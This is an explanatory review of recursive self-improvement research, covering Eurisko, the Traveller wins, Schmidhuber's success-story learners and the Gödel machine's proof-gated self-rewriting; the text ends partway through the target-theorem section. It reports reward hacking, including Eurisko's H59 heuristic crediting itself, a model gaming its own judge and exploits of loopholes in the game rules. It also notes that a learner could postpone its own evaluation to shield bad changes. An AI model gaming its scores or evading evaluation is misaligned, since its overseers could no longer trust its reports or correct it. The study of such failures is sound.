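# Low-compute recursive self-improvement: the track record from Eurisko to self-modifying coding agents

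## What recursive self-improvement means and how to tell whether gains compound

In recursive self-improvement, a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. A program that rewrites its own code to run faster has improved itself, but the process is recursive only if the rewritten program is also better at finding the next rewrite. Researchers have tried to build such systems since the 1970s. Eurisko, a program that wrote its own problem-solving rules, was the first well-known attempt. Many of these attempts were low-compute, meaning they sought gains from better software on a small or fixed hardware budget.

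Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some writers apply "recursive self-improvement" to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology in history. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Neither definition settles whether one gain makes the next easier, which the original argument for the idea depends on.

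### Good's argument, and why a developer short of chips would want it to hold

The argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He also concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*).

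A machine that can design a better successor might not start an intelligence explosion, because each successor might improve on the last by a smaller margin. The argument for an explosion therefore also needs what the philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), calls the "proportionality thesis", that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways this premise could fail. Good ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or progress may be limited by some input other than intelligence, such as human labour, data or computing time for experiments.

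Good thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", so he did not expect the explosion to start on modest hardware. A developer with few chips has reason to hope he was wrong. If better software also reduces the compute needed to find further improvements, the developer can make progress without waiting for more hardware, and a rival's larger data centres are less of an advantage.

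Chinese AI companies are the clearest present case. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a White House figure that 74% of the world's computing power is in the United States, which also restricts China's access to the best Nvidia chips. An analyst Osmonbekov interviewed credits Chinese laboratories with algorithms that cut the computation needed for attention, which a language model uses to relate each piece of text to the others, by a factor of about ten. In December 2026 Yan Junjie, the founder of the Shanghai company MiniMax, said limited computing power was the biggest constraint on its new model, M4. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that Yan said a redesign had made the model 55 times more efficient in two months. Chinese companies' ambitions go beyond efficiency. *China races against US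 for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year.

A 55-fold gain shows how much room for improvement the earlier software had. It is not yet evidence for Good's argument, because a team of engineers did the redesign and nothing in Yan's statement suggests that M4 will make the next one easier.

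### Answers, lasting changes and the improver

When a coding agent fails a test, reads the error message and corrects its program, it changes its answer but starts the next task unchanged. If the agent saves a debugging tool it wrote along the way, or its developers train it further on its successful attempts, the change lasts because the tool or the new weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) will affect later tasks. Neither change necessarily affects the improver, the part of the system that proposes changes. An agent alters its improver when, for instance, it rewrites the instructions it uses to decide which tools are worth building.

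Most recent systems of this kind have two parts. The base model is a pretrained language model that usually stays fixed, and the scaffold is the code, prompts and tools around it that make it an agent. Rewriting the scaffold can make a lasting change to how the agent does its tasks, to the improver, or to both if the same code does both jobs. A system's ability to edit its improver doesn't show that the edits help.

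Some systems can also alter the evaluator, which is the test, score or judge used to decide which changes to keep. A rising score is then weak evidence of improvement by itself, because the standard may have become easier. Early and late scores are comparable only if they are measured against a fixed outside reference.

### Five claims that a study can make

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines 114 studies of self-improving systems. It separates five claims and sets out the evidence each one needs. Several of the claims depend on held-out tasks, meaning tasks not used to choose which changes to keep.

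| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Product gain | The final system does its tasks better than the starting system | Scores for both on held-out tasks, at equal running cost, from a grader that does not share the evaluator's errors |
| Accumulation | Performance rises over successive rounds | Scores on one fixed set of held-out tasks after each round |
| Repeatability | The loop produces gains again when researchers restart it | Two or more independent runs of the whole loop, with the spread of results |
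| Improver gain | A later improver makes better successors than an earlier one, from the same start and on the same budget | A swap test |
| Compounding | Improver gains keep growing over successive rounds | Repeated swap tests over a stated number of rounds, with total cost |

Even the product claim is easy to get wrong. Chen and colleagues analyze a loop that tries 99 useless changes and keeps any that beats the best score so far. If the scores contain independent random errors, the loop will accept about four of the changes on average. If those errors are also normally distributed, the reported score will rise by about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise, but the expected gain on held-out tasks with an unbiased grader is zero.

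Held-out tasks don't protect against a grader that makes the same mistakes as the evaluator. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained against its own judge. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy against hidden correct answers stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors. This is reward hacking, in which the measured score rises without any progress on what it was meant to measure.

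A loop can satisfy a later one of the five claims without satisfying all the earlier ones. It may end with a better system every time it is run, yet make the system worse in some of its middle rounds. An improver may also get better while the system it works on stops improving. Most importantly, a loop whose improver never changes can satisfy product gain, accumulation and repeatability. Such a loop may be very useful, but it is ordinary optimization. Good's argument requires at least improver gain.

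### The swap test

Improver gain is hard to see in a single run because the improver and the system it works on change together. For example, a hypothetical agent that repairs software scores 40 out of 100 on held-out tasks. Its original improver spends $500 and raises the score to 52. In the same round, the agent rewrites its improver, and the new version spends another $500 to raise the score to 58. The first gain was 12 points and the second was 6, so the new improver looks half as good as the old one.

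A swap test gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget, then compares the successors they produce. The researchers go back to the agent that scored 52 and give the old improver $500 to work on it. Suppose it raises the score only to 55. The new improver raised the same agent's score to 58, a gain of 6 points instead of 3, so the rewriting did produce a better improver, and the gains shrank because the remaining faults were harder to repair. If the old improver had also reached 58, the test would have shown no gain from the new improver. A careful team would repeat both runs several times, since either result could be luck.

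The two arms must start from the same system, because systems with equal scores can differ in how easy they are to improve. If two agents both score 52, one may have several easy repairs left and the other none, and any improver would look better on the first. A popular alternative compares a full run in which the improver may change with a full run in which it stays frozen. This measures whether letting the improver change improves the result over the whole run. But after the first round the two runs are usually working on different systems, so the comparison can't isolate the advantage the later improver would have if both started from the same system.

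Researchers have run swap tests, including one by Tan and colleagues in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), whose outer loop rewrites the improver. Using one released system, they gave the original and rewritten improvers the same budget and judged both on the same sealed tasks. The rewritten improver added 7.2 points on average and the original added 4.9. Chen and colleagues describe another team's test, from work on a system called AIDE². That team compared an agent its loop had discovered with one human engineers had built, using each as the improver in three runs. The two arms finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and the team called the result inconclusive.

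### A simple model of successive gains

Whether improvement accelerates or levels off depends on how each gain compares with the one before. Suppose every round has the same budget, the first round adds 10 points on a scale with no ceiling, and each later gain is *r* times the previous one. After *n* rounds, the total gain is 10 × (1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*) for any *r* other than 1. When *r* is below 1, the total approaches 10/(1 − *r*) but never exceeds it.

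| Each gain as a multiple of the last | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 61.1 | 159.4 | no limit |

If each gain is half the last, the loop is nearly finished after five rounds. If each gain is 1.1 times the last, growth continues until it reaches an outside limit, such as a shortage of data or the capacity of the hardware. The size of the first gain doesn't affect which of these happens. A loop that gains 40 points in its first round and half as much in each round after that will never gain more than 80 points in total.

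Yudkowsky calls the same idea *k*, after the factor by which neutrons multiply in a nuclear reactor. The argument for *k* below 1, an "intelligence fizzle", is that many search problems require exponentially more computation for each further step of performance. Yudkowsky argues for *k* well above 1 by pointing to human evolution, which does not seem to have needed exponentially more selection for each large advance in cognition. Both arguments rely on analogy, and neither shows what *k* is for any particular program.

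The multiple *r* combines two opposing effects. If the improver becomes 20% more productive every round while the remaining improvements become twice as hard to find, *r* is 1.2 × 0.5, or 0.6, and the eventual total is 25 points instead of the 20 that a fixed improver would have reached. Repeated swap tests would show the improver's lead over the original growing each time, which is compounding by the definition above, but the gains would still shrink toward zero. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) expresses this balance as the research productivity that a gain returns to the development process, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Gains amplify only while this ratio is above 1. More money or hardware can speed up progress without changing the ratio, so rapid progress alone is weak evidence of recursion. Growing gains aren't proof of it either,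 because a fixed improver can produce them for a while when it reaches improvements that are easier to find.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* fits the pattern of a better improver with shrinking returns. Its rewritten improver gained about 50% more per round than the original, but the gains still shrank from round to round, as Tan and colleagues expect of any loop that draws on a fixed base.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration sustains itself only if the percentage growth rate rises as the technology improves, with human labour and computing power held constant. A system that started at 100 points and grew by 10% every round, so that each gain was 1.1 times the last, would be exactly at the threshold because its percentage growth rate would stay constant. For the AI industry as a whole, they estimate that acceleration would sustain itself only if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities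 Index, a combined measure of model ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9%, but say it has been increasing.

### Which costs to count

A claim to have improved a system with little compute depends on which computation is counted. Proposing changes uses compute, even when the evaluator rejects them. Evaluating them can use more, because each candidate may have to attempt a whole set of tasks. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) states that the budget for a fair comparison of improvers includes finding and validating the new mechanism as well as running it.

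Both costs recur in every round of the loop. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that gains per round typically shrink while these costs do not. If each round costs $1,000, for example, successive gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 points cost $100, $200 and $400 a point. The survey also describes pressure to use larger base models, which make the loop work better but raise the price of every call. A fair test of the loop therefore gives the starting system the same budget for plain search, such as generating many answers and keeping the best.

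Human labour is the input most easily overlooked. People choose the tasks, write the tests and fix the loop when it breaks. In a robotics project that Chen and colleagues discuss, the researchers made about two repairs to the surrounding software for every new skill the loop accepted, and after 123 rounds the robot had never completed its target task.

A count of the compute a system uses should also include the training of any base model it borrows. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) treats pretraining as work done in advance that later tasks reuse, so a system's apparent efficiency depends on what one counts as part of the system. The allegations against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, raise the same question of what to count. Osmonbekov reports that American agencies accuse it and five other companies of training on the outputs of American models, which the agencies say allowed DeepSeek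 to understate its training cost as $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry calls the accusations groundless.

An agent that runs on a frontier model is low-compute only if the compute used to train that model is left out. Leaving it out does little harm in a swap test, where both improvers can use the same base model. But it matters a great deal when someone claims that software has replaced hardware, because much of the computation happened during training, before the loop began.

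## Eurisko, 1976–1984: a program that wrote its own heuristics

Eurisko had no pretrained model, so it mainly required machine time and its author's labour. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University for most of the project, conceived it in 1976 as the successor to the Automated Mathematician (AM), the program he wrote for his doctorate. AM had made a series of discoveries and then stopped finding new ones. Lenat blamed AM's fixed set of rules and tried to build a program that could write new rules.

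### AM and why it ran dry

AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and a few hundred heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing promising things to try. One heuristic was to look for examples of any new concept. Another was to generalize a concept that had few examples.

Each concept was defined by a short program, written in Lisp, that checked whether something was an instance of the concept. AM made new concepts by altering these definitions. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) describes the alteration that led AM to numbers. The original program tested whether two sets were equal by taking an element from the first set, checking that the second set contained it, removing it from both, and repeating until both were empty. Randomly chosen sets are rarely equal, so a heuristic directed AM to make the test more general. AM dropped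 the check and removed any one element from each set on every pass. The altered program returns "true" when both sets run out together, so it tests whether they have the same number of elements.

From there AM reached addition, multiplication and, by looking for numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes. It also reached Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. But Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, which is based on interviews with Lenat, that after about 200 discoveries AM began to define useless things, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat had written the heuristics for sets, and he concluded that they gave poor guidance about numbers. When he added some new heuristics by hand, the share rose slightly.

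People pick up new rules of thumb as they learn a field, and Lenat wanted Eurisko to do the same. He planned to treat heuristics as another kind of concept, which the program could alter and test as AM had done with sets. Eurisko would therefore use its heuristics to improve heuristics as well as other concepts.

### How Eurisko worked

Eurisko stored every concept as a "unit", a record made of named "slots". *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) prints the unit for an energy gun, a weapon in a war game. Its slots record what kind of thing the gun is, which unit holds its firing range, who created the unit and how valuable it is. The gun had two values, each on a scale from 0 to 1000. The first measured how useful the gun was on a ship, and fell from 500 to 100 after simulated battles in which thick armour stopped the gun completely. The second measured how useful the unit had been to the program's own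 research, and fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko spent time looking for analogies with other weapons and found little.

Heuristics were also units, with slots for their conditions, actions and worth. A rule that advised generalizing anything that was often useful could therefore apply to a mathematical function, another heuristic or itself.

Eurisko ran three nested loops. The outer loop picked a topic, such as games or number theory. The middle loop picked a task from the topic's agenda, which listed proposed tasks with reasons and ratings. The inner loop picked a heuristic that might help with the task. Each loop selected something, executed it, and then reviewed the result. Before starting the top task, Eurisko rechecked the reasons for it, because they might no longer hold. If a task failed, the program usually put it back on the agenda along with new tasks that might help it succeed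 next time.

Lenat traces one heuristic, H12, through a mutation:

1. H12 had fired many times. Another heuristic advised generalizing any operation with a long record of success, so it added a task to generalize H12.
2. When that task came up, a further heuristic found that H12's first test of relevance joined several conditions with AND. It made a copy, H12′, with OR in place of AND.
3. H12′ passed this first test much more often than H12, because any one condition was now enough. But it passed the stricter second test no more often, and the first test ran no faster.
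4. Eurisko deleted H12′ and wrote a few heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, another banned generalizing the first relevance test, and a third banned changing the main connective in any slot.
5. Because most of these bans were probably too broad, the program followed each only some of the time and kept records. The first ban and a variant of the second became permanent.

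This episode produced a rule about how to change rules, the kind of change that could lead to an improver gain. In another case, a heuristic improved itself. It proposed new concepts by swapping the contents of slots, but it used so much time that Eurisko made a version that ran only when plenty of computing time was available. The new version's worth rose, the original's fell, and Eurisko archived the original.

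Not every heuristic that Eurisko derived was new. It used a very general rule about making two slots coincide to derive the heuristic of studying what a function does when both its inputs are the same. This heuristic turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. It is powerful, but AM had already used it in the 1970s.

### Why mutation worked on mathematics and failed on heuristics

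Lenat's first attempts to let heuristics modify heuristics failed repeatedly, and in 1983 he explained the failures by revising his account of why AM had succeeded. AM's definitions were often only a couple of lines of Lisp, a language with close ties to mathematics. Replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets, for example, defined a list of lists, another meaningful concept. Small changes to short definitions therefore often gave good mathematics, even though AM had little information about what the definitions meant. As AM's definitions grew to half a page, such changes stopped working.

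Random changes worked much worse on heuristics. Each heuristic had one block of code for its conditions and another for its actions, and some blocks ran to more than a page. A random change to a long program usually breaks it or does nothing. In Lisp, for instance, AND can join two independent conditions, but it can also make the first condition a safety check for the second. Removing an independent condition is harmless, but removing a safety check may crash the program.

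To fix this, Lenat built a new representation language, RLL, with Russ Greiner and Greg Harris. They broke the big blocks of code into dozens of specialized slots. For example, many heuristics printed a message just before they finished, so a slot for final printing replaced the code each had used for this. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3. Each slot also had a known purpose and format, so a change to it was likely to be meaningful. According to Lenat, the same mutation operators then produced a high proportion of good heuristics.

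This greatly improved the program's ability to improve itself, but people made most of the change. Lenat's group defined many of the slots by hand before Eurisko began to add its own, about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known result came from Trillion Credit Squadron, a contest based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player spent a trillion credits on a fleet of warships under more than 100 pages of rules. Fleet design decided most battles, and a computer could simulate them. There were far too many legal fleets to search exhaustively, because a fleet could have up to 100 ships and each ship involved about 50 design choices.

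Lenat entered 146 units by hand to describe the game, along with a starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, randomly at first, and simulated a battle between two versions, which took 2 to 30 minutes. It then listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed several rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. It tested the rules against recorded battles. If more than one survived, it designed fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others. The rules that passed guided later changes. Johnson puts the total at about 10,000 battles.

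Most human entrants brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, of which 75 were slow, heavily armoured vessels with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and destroyed 5. After four exchanges it had 46 ships left and the opponent had 1.

The fleet also contained a tiny, agile ship that normal weapons could not hit. Its value had emerged by accident in a simulated battle, when a lifeboat survived round after round with the rest of its fleet gone. In the 1981 final, Lenat, who had never played the game before the tournament, pointed out to his opponent that the rules let him leave only this ship at the front, repair all the others and restart the battle as often as he liked. The opponent surrendered without fighting.

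Many of the program's ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. One type of hit cut a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first such hit still left enough crew. Lenat says most of these findings concerned fine details of the rules and might have little application to real naval design. Exploiting the rules served his goal of winning the tournament, which the simulator was meant to measure, but the same behaviour would have been reward hacking in a program for designing real warships.

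The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and, according to Johnson, released the final version only a week or so before the event. Lenat said a week would not have been enough for the program to find a winning fleet in the first year. But many of the general heuristics from 1981 still applied. One was that the best design choice usually lies close to an extreme but not quite at it, and Eurisko used it to design a ship with strong weapons and almost no defence. The program won again. The organizers then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he withdrew.

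The second win is the best evidence that Eurisko got better at improving things, because heuristics learned on one problem seem to have sped up work on the next. But Lenat did not report a swap test, which would have given the original heuristics the same new game rules and the same machine time. He also knew the game much better by 1982, which could explain some of the speedup.

The work on the game used 1,300 hours of processor time on Xerox 1100 machines, personal computers designed to run Lisp. Each morning Lenat read the night's results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked, so he was part of the evaluator throughout. He credited about 60% of the win to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and added that neither could have won alone.

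### Chip designs and the other domains

Lenat's team spent roughly ten times as much machine time on three-dimensional computer chips, which stack components on top of one another. Eurisko first combined regions of semiconductor material and quickly reproduced standard devices such as the MOSFET transistor. James Gibbons, a Stanford professor and the project's expert, thought this was too low a level to work at, so the team switched to paths of electrical conduction. Heuristics that favoured symmetry then led to a device of seven small regions that computes the logical functions NAND and OR at once. It became the basic building block of the team's designs. About one in 500 plausible candidates proved interesting.

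Another chip result began as a bug. Eurisko removed some conditions from a piece of code, including the checks that kept the code inside a rectangular grid. Positions on the right-hand edge then had neighbours on the left-hand edge, and the program produced a remarkably small memory cell. When Lenat's team examined the design, they found the error and also found that the cell would work if built on a Möbius strip, a band with a half-twist.

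Lenat also reports on six other domains:

| Domain | What Eurisko produced | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Set theory and number theory | 200 interesting concepts out of 1,000 considered in 500 hours, including 11 heuristics and 7 kinds of slot | No powerful new heuristic specific to either field |
| Lisp programming | A speed-up that exposed a bug in the Lisp system, and occasional improvements to its own code | Most changes to its own code were useless or caused errors |
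| Simulated evolution | Rules that made useful changes occur together, such as thicker and whiter fur | No known bearing on real biology |
| Other games | Versions of general strategies adapted to Go | Weak play |
| Heuristics | Rules about changing rules, such as the ban on replacing AND with OR | Strange bugs, including a rule that raised its own score |
| Representation | New kinds of slot, such as separate lists for the gates and wires of a chip | Rarely happened |

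Lenat singled out fleet design and chip design as the two areas where the program found both valuable concepts and useful new heuristics. Few people had explored either field, and in both a program could test a design without waiting for an outside experiment. In mathematics, centuries of work had left little for shallow exploration to find.

### Control code, self-credit and the protected layer

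Eurisko stored its own control loops as units so that it could rewrite them. Lenat admits that such rewriting "has always resulted in bugs", which he blames on the program's inadequate grasp of programming and of learning. Storing the loops explicitly still let Eurisko explain to a user what it was doing and detect a possible infinite loop by comparing a rule's running time with past records. But Eurisko successfully modified only its heuristics and slots, and people still wrote the loops that ran them.

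Editing heuristics caused a different problem. One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat's team was excited but could not see why it scored so high. After monitoring it closely, they found that whenever another rule produced a conjecture with a high score, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko credited heuristics for the worth of what they created, so H59's worth rose even though it did nothing useful.

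This is an early and unusually clear case of reward hacking, which has appeared in many forms in later systems. Nothing suggests that H59 contained any representation of cheating. A process that generates many rules and favours those with high scores will favour a rule that raises its own score, however it does so.

Lenat found it hard to prevent this kind of trick in general, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might write there. He eventually added a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. Its effectiveness also depended on what it covered. H59 had entered a name in a slot, as heuristics routinely did, without rewriting the scoring procedure, so protecting only the scoring formula would not have prevented the same trick.

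A second bug arose during what Lenat calls an ill-advised experiment, when Eurisko created a heuristic to delete all machine-made heuristics, on the premise that they were all terrible. That heuristic was itself machine-made, and by luck it was one of the first the program deleted, which fixed the bug.

### How much did the program do?

Doubts about Eurisko began with AM, which Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used to illustrate a wider complaint that AI researchers built impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. Lenat had said that AM's control structure only picked the top task and tried to carry it out. Ritchie and Hanna pointed out that some rules did not fit the simple format he described, and that others relied on undefined phrases such as "structurally similar". Lenat defended his account of the control loop but conceded that he had described some rules inadequately.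 He had published more than 240 rules, but the code contained about 150, some of them very large.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown made the more damaging concession that a program that generates enough short pieces of Lisp will sometimes produce ones that an observer can read as important mathematics. On this view, AM owed much of its early success to the fit between Lisp and mathematics, and its high hit rate reflected how common interesting mathematics was among short Lisp programs as much as the quality of its heuristics. They considered the fit itself a discovery, because researchers might design languages for other fields so that small random changes would be just as fruitful.

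Ken Haase, a researcher at MIT who partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko, found another cause of the stall. Haase (1987) explains in *Discovery Systems* that discovery can continue only if the program can use its new concepts to build further ones. AM's step from sets to numbers did not meet this condition. A heuristic called CANONIZE replaced every element of a collection with the same symbol, so that any two collections of equal size became identical. Lenat looked at these strings of identical symbols and named them "Numbers", so a person supplied the meaning at AM's most important step. CANONIZE could not work on its own output, because it recognized patterns in list structure and had just erased that structure. It fired only once and could not be part of a continuing process of discovery.

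By then AM's failure had at least three explanations: missing heuristics, overlong definitions and unproductive concepts. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. The closest thing to such a study was Lenat's attempt to add a few heuristics by hand. AM improved only slightly, which suggests that missing heuristics were not the whole problem.

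Similarly, an ordinary search program might have done as well as Eurisko in the Traveller tournaments. An online discussion, *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, proposes testing this with standard machine learning or genetic programming, in which a program mutates candidate solutions and keeps the best. The proposer suspects that the game was vulnerable to anyone who simulated enough battles. Other participants suggest that Lenat was trying to win, while most entrants were there to role-play. The discussion reports no completed attempt.

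The game designers' own computer analysis counts against the sceptics, because it favoured about 20 huge ships, close to the fleet that Lenat started from. But the designers used linear programming, which assumes that costs and benefits change in proportion, so it is badly suited to finding a trick like the crew of 101, which depends on a sudden threshold. Random mutation with simulated battles would be a fairer comparison. Lenat said that random mutation made almost no progress in his evolution experiments, but he reported no such comparison for the fleets.

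For 40 years outsiders could not check the program, because Lenat kept the code private and later said he had no copy. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the programmer White_Flame describes how it surfaced in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death. White_Flame searched for the names of AM's files, which Lenat had printed in his thesis, and found Lenat's old directories in a public archive of Stanford computer files. A password had protected them while Lenat was alive. They contained AM, Eurisko and material related to Traveller. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published a version, *EURISKO*, with instructions for running it on a modern revival of Lenat's Lisp system. White_Flame reports that the code needed almost no changes.

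The code therefore confirms that Eurisko was a real, working program. The archive also includes a log of a run on 20 March 1981, in which Lenat (1981) recorded Eurisko applying a heuristic called H1 to itself. H1 was a rule for making narrower versions of any action that sometimes worked well but usually failed. The program produced five variants. One differed only in its short description, which had lost two words. Another changed a number that controlled when a message appeared on the screen, from 13 to 9, but a third changed the heuristic's test of relevance. Eurisko then looked for uses of all five, and the log shows no results before the run stopped at task 118, with Lenat inspecting and editing the heuristics by hand.

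One early run can't represent 10,000 hours of work, and some of Lenat's published examples are from later. The log does show how many changes to heuristics could make no difference, even after the move to slots. Lenat acknowledged in 1983 that a surprising share of attempts to generalize heuristics produced rules that behaved just like the originals. Running the old code also doesn't reproduce the tournament wins, which would require the Traveller units, the simulator and some way to separate the program's choices from those Lenat made every morning.

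### Why Lenat turned to Cyc

Before Eurisko could discover anything in a new field, people had to enter a large amount of knowledge about it by hand. The Traveller game alone took 146 units. Lenat had hoped to describe every function in the program's own code as a unit, so that Eurisko could reason about itself, but by 1983 only about half of the functions had units. When he tried to have Eurisko learn about its users, it learned very little because it had almost no knowledge of people to build on.

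In a passage from their paper reproduced in *Doug Lenat* (2023), Lenat and Brown called "knowledge acquisition" the chief bottleneck in building large AI programs. They still hoped that Eurisko could relieve part of it by extending its own vocabulary of slots. In 1984 Lenat instead began Cyc, a project in which people would write down an enormous body of common-sense knowledge for a computer to use. According to White_Flame, Lenat originally intended Cyc as a knowledge assistant for Eurisko, whose discovery methods could resume once they had enough knowledge to work with.

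## Gödel machines: self-modification only after a proof

Eurisko depended on Lenat to judge its new heuristics each morning. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, spent much of the next two decades on learning programs that could evaluate their own changes. His programs of the 1990s made a change, measured their rewards, and undid the change if it did not increase them. In 2003 he proposed the Gödel machine, which would change its code only after proving the change was worth making.

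### Learners that undo their own changes

Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis extended genetic programming so that the procedures for mutating programs could also evolve. Schmidhuber (2017) lists the thesis as the "First concrete RSI" (recursive self-improvement), although Eurisko was already rewriting its own heuristics by 1983. In 1993 he described a neural network that could change its own weights. From 1994 he worked on the success-story algorithm, a rule for deciding which self-modifications to keep.

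*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) explains and tests the rule. Before a learner changes its policy (its rules for choosing actions), it saves the old version. It places occasional marks in its history, recording the time and the total reward so far. At each evaluation, it compares the average reward per step since the latest mark with the average since the mark before. If the recent average is not higher, the learner restores the policy it had at the latest mark, deletes that mark and repeats the test on the one before.

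Suppose a learner has earned 98 points by step 1,000. It placed mark A at step 400, with 20 points, and mark B at step 800, with 80 points. Since B it has averaged 18/200, or 0.09 points a step, and since A it has averaged 78/600, or 0.13. The learner therefore undoes everything it changed after B. Its average since A is still above its lifetime average of 0.098, so it keeps the changes it made between A and B. If *R*(*t*) is the total reward by time *t*, the surviving marks *t*₁, *t*₂, … *t*ₖ always satisfy

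*R*(*t*)/*t* < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₁))/(*t* − *t*₁) < … < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*ₖ))/(*t* − *t*ₖ).

The rule credits an early change with rewards that arrive after later changes, so it favours changes that make later learning more productive. But the learner has only one history, so the algorithm may undo a good change if the tasks happen to get harder afterwards, or keep a useless one if they get easier.

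In one experiment, an agent had to find up to seven goals in a maze. It looked for programs by Levin search, which gives each candidate program running time in proportion to its assumed probability. After each success, the agent raised the probabilities of the instructions in the winning program, and the success-story algorithm could later undo these changes. Plain Levin search needed 27.8 million steps to find all seven goals. With the success-story algorithm, the agent needed 230,000 steps when it first faced all seven, and 873,000 for the whole run, including 30 earlier rounds with fewer goals. Without the algorithm, the same agent took 1.82 million steps and ended with 996 changes in force, compared with 63 with the algorithm.

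The agent had already found six of the seven goals in earlier rounds, but plain search needed 17.3 million steps for the seventh alone. The later search was therefore much better than the original at finding a new goal. This comes close to a successful swap test, though only within one maze. The methods for searching and for updating the probabilities never changed.

A second system could also change how it modified itself. Its policy was a set of probabilities for choosing instructions, and one instruction raised the probability of others, including itself. The system learned five functions of increasing difficulty, from *x* + *y* to (*x* + *y* − *z*)⁸. It learned the last after about 10⁸ trials, while Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed 10¹⁷. About 200 of its 500,000 self-modifications survived. It used the self-modifying instruction much more often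 early in the run than near the end, but Schmidhuber and colleagues say it is difficult to tell how much better it had become at modifying itself. They report no comparison with a system whose self-modification rules stayed fixed, and learning the easier functions first may account for much of the speed-up.

The design also let the learner postpone its own evaluation by choosing how many rewards had to arrive before the next test. A learner with this choice could protect a bad change from the rule meant to undo it, at least for a while. For the function experiment, the researchers fixed the number at five.

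### How the Gödel machine works

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, replaced this trial and error with proof. He named the design after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself. The machine starts with three main pieces of software:

- A solver chooses the machine's actions. It can be any existing learning method, even a poor one.
- A set of axioms describes how the hardware executes each instruction, what the original software is, what the designer knows about the environment, and how to calculate utility, the quantity the machine should maximize.
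- A proof searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it would raise utility.

The axioms can describe the software that contains them without circularity, because a program can include instructions for printing its own text. The searcher builds proofs with a small set of instructions that can add an axiom or apply a rule of logic but cannot insert an invalid step. One instruction turns the observed contents of memory into a theorem, so the machine can also use information from its inputs.

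The replacement program may rewrite any of this software, including the axioms and the proof searcher. Lenat had protected part of Eurisko's code from the rest of the program. A Gödel machine's safeguard is the requirement for a proof, and the machine can drop even that requirement if it proves that doing so would raise utility.

### The target theorem

The machine switches programs only when it has proved a "target theorem" of this form:

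*u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (switchbit(*t*₁) = 1), Env(*t*₁)] > *u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (switchbit(*t*₁) = 0), Env(*t*₁)]

Here *s*(*t*₁) is the machine's complete internal state at time *t*₁, Env(*t*₁) is the state of the environment, and the switchbit is a bit that starts the replacement program when it equals 1. The symbol ⊕ means "with this bit set as follows". Utility *u* is typically the expected sum of all rewards over the rest of the machine's life. The theorem means that the machine can expect more reward if it switches at *t*₁ than if it leaves its present software running. The time *t*₁ is slightly in the future because checking the theorem and making the switch take time.

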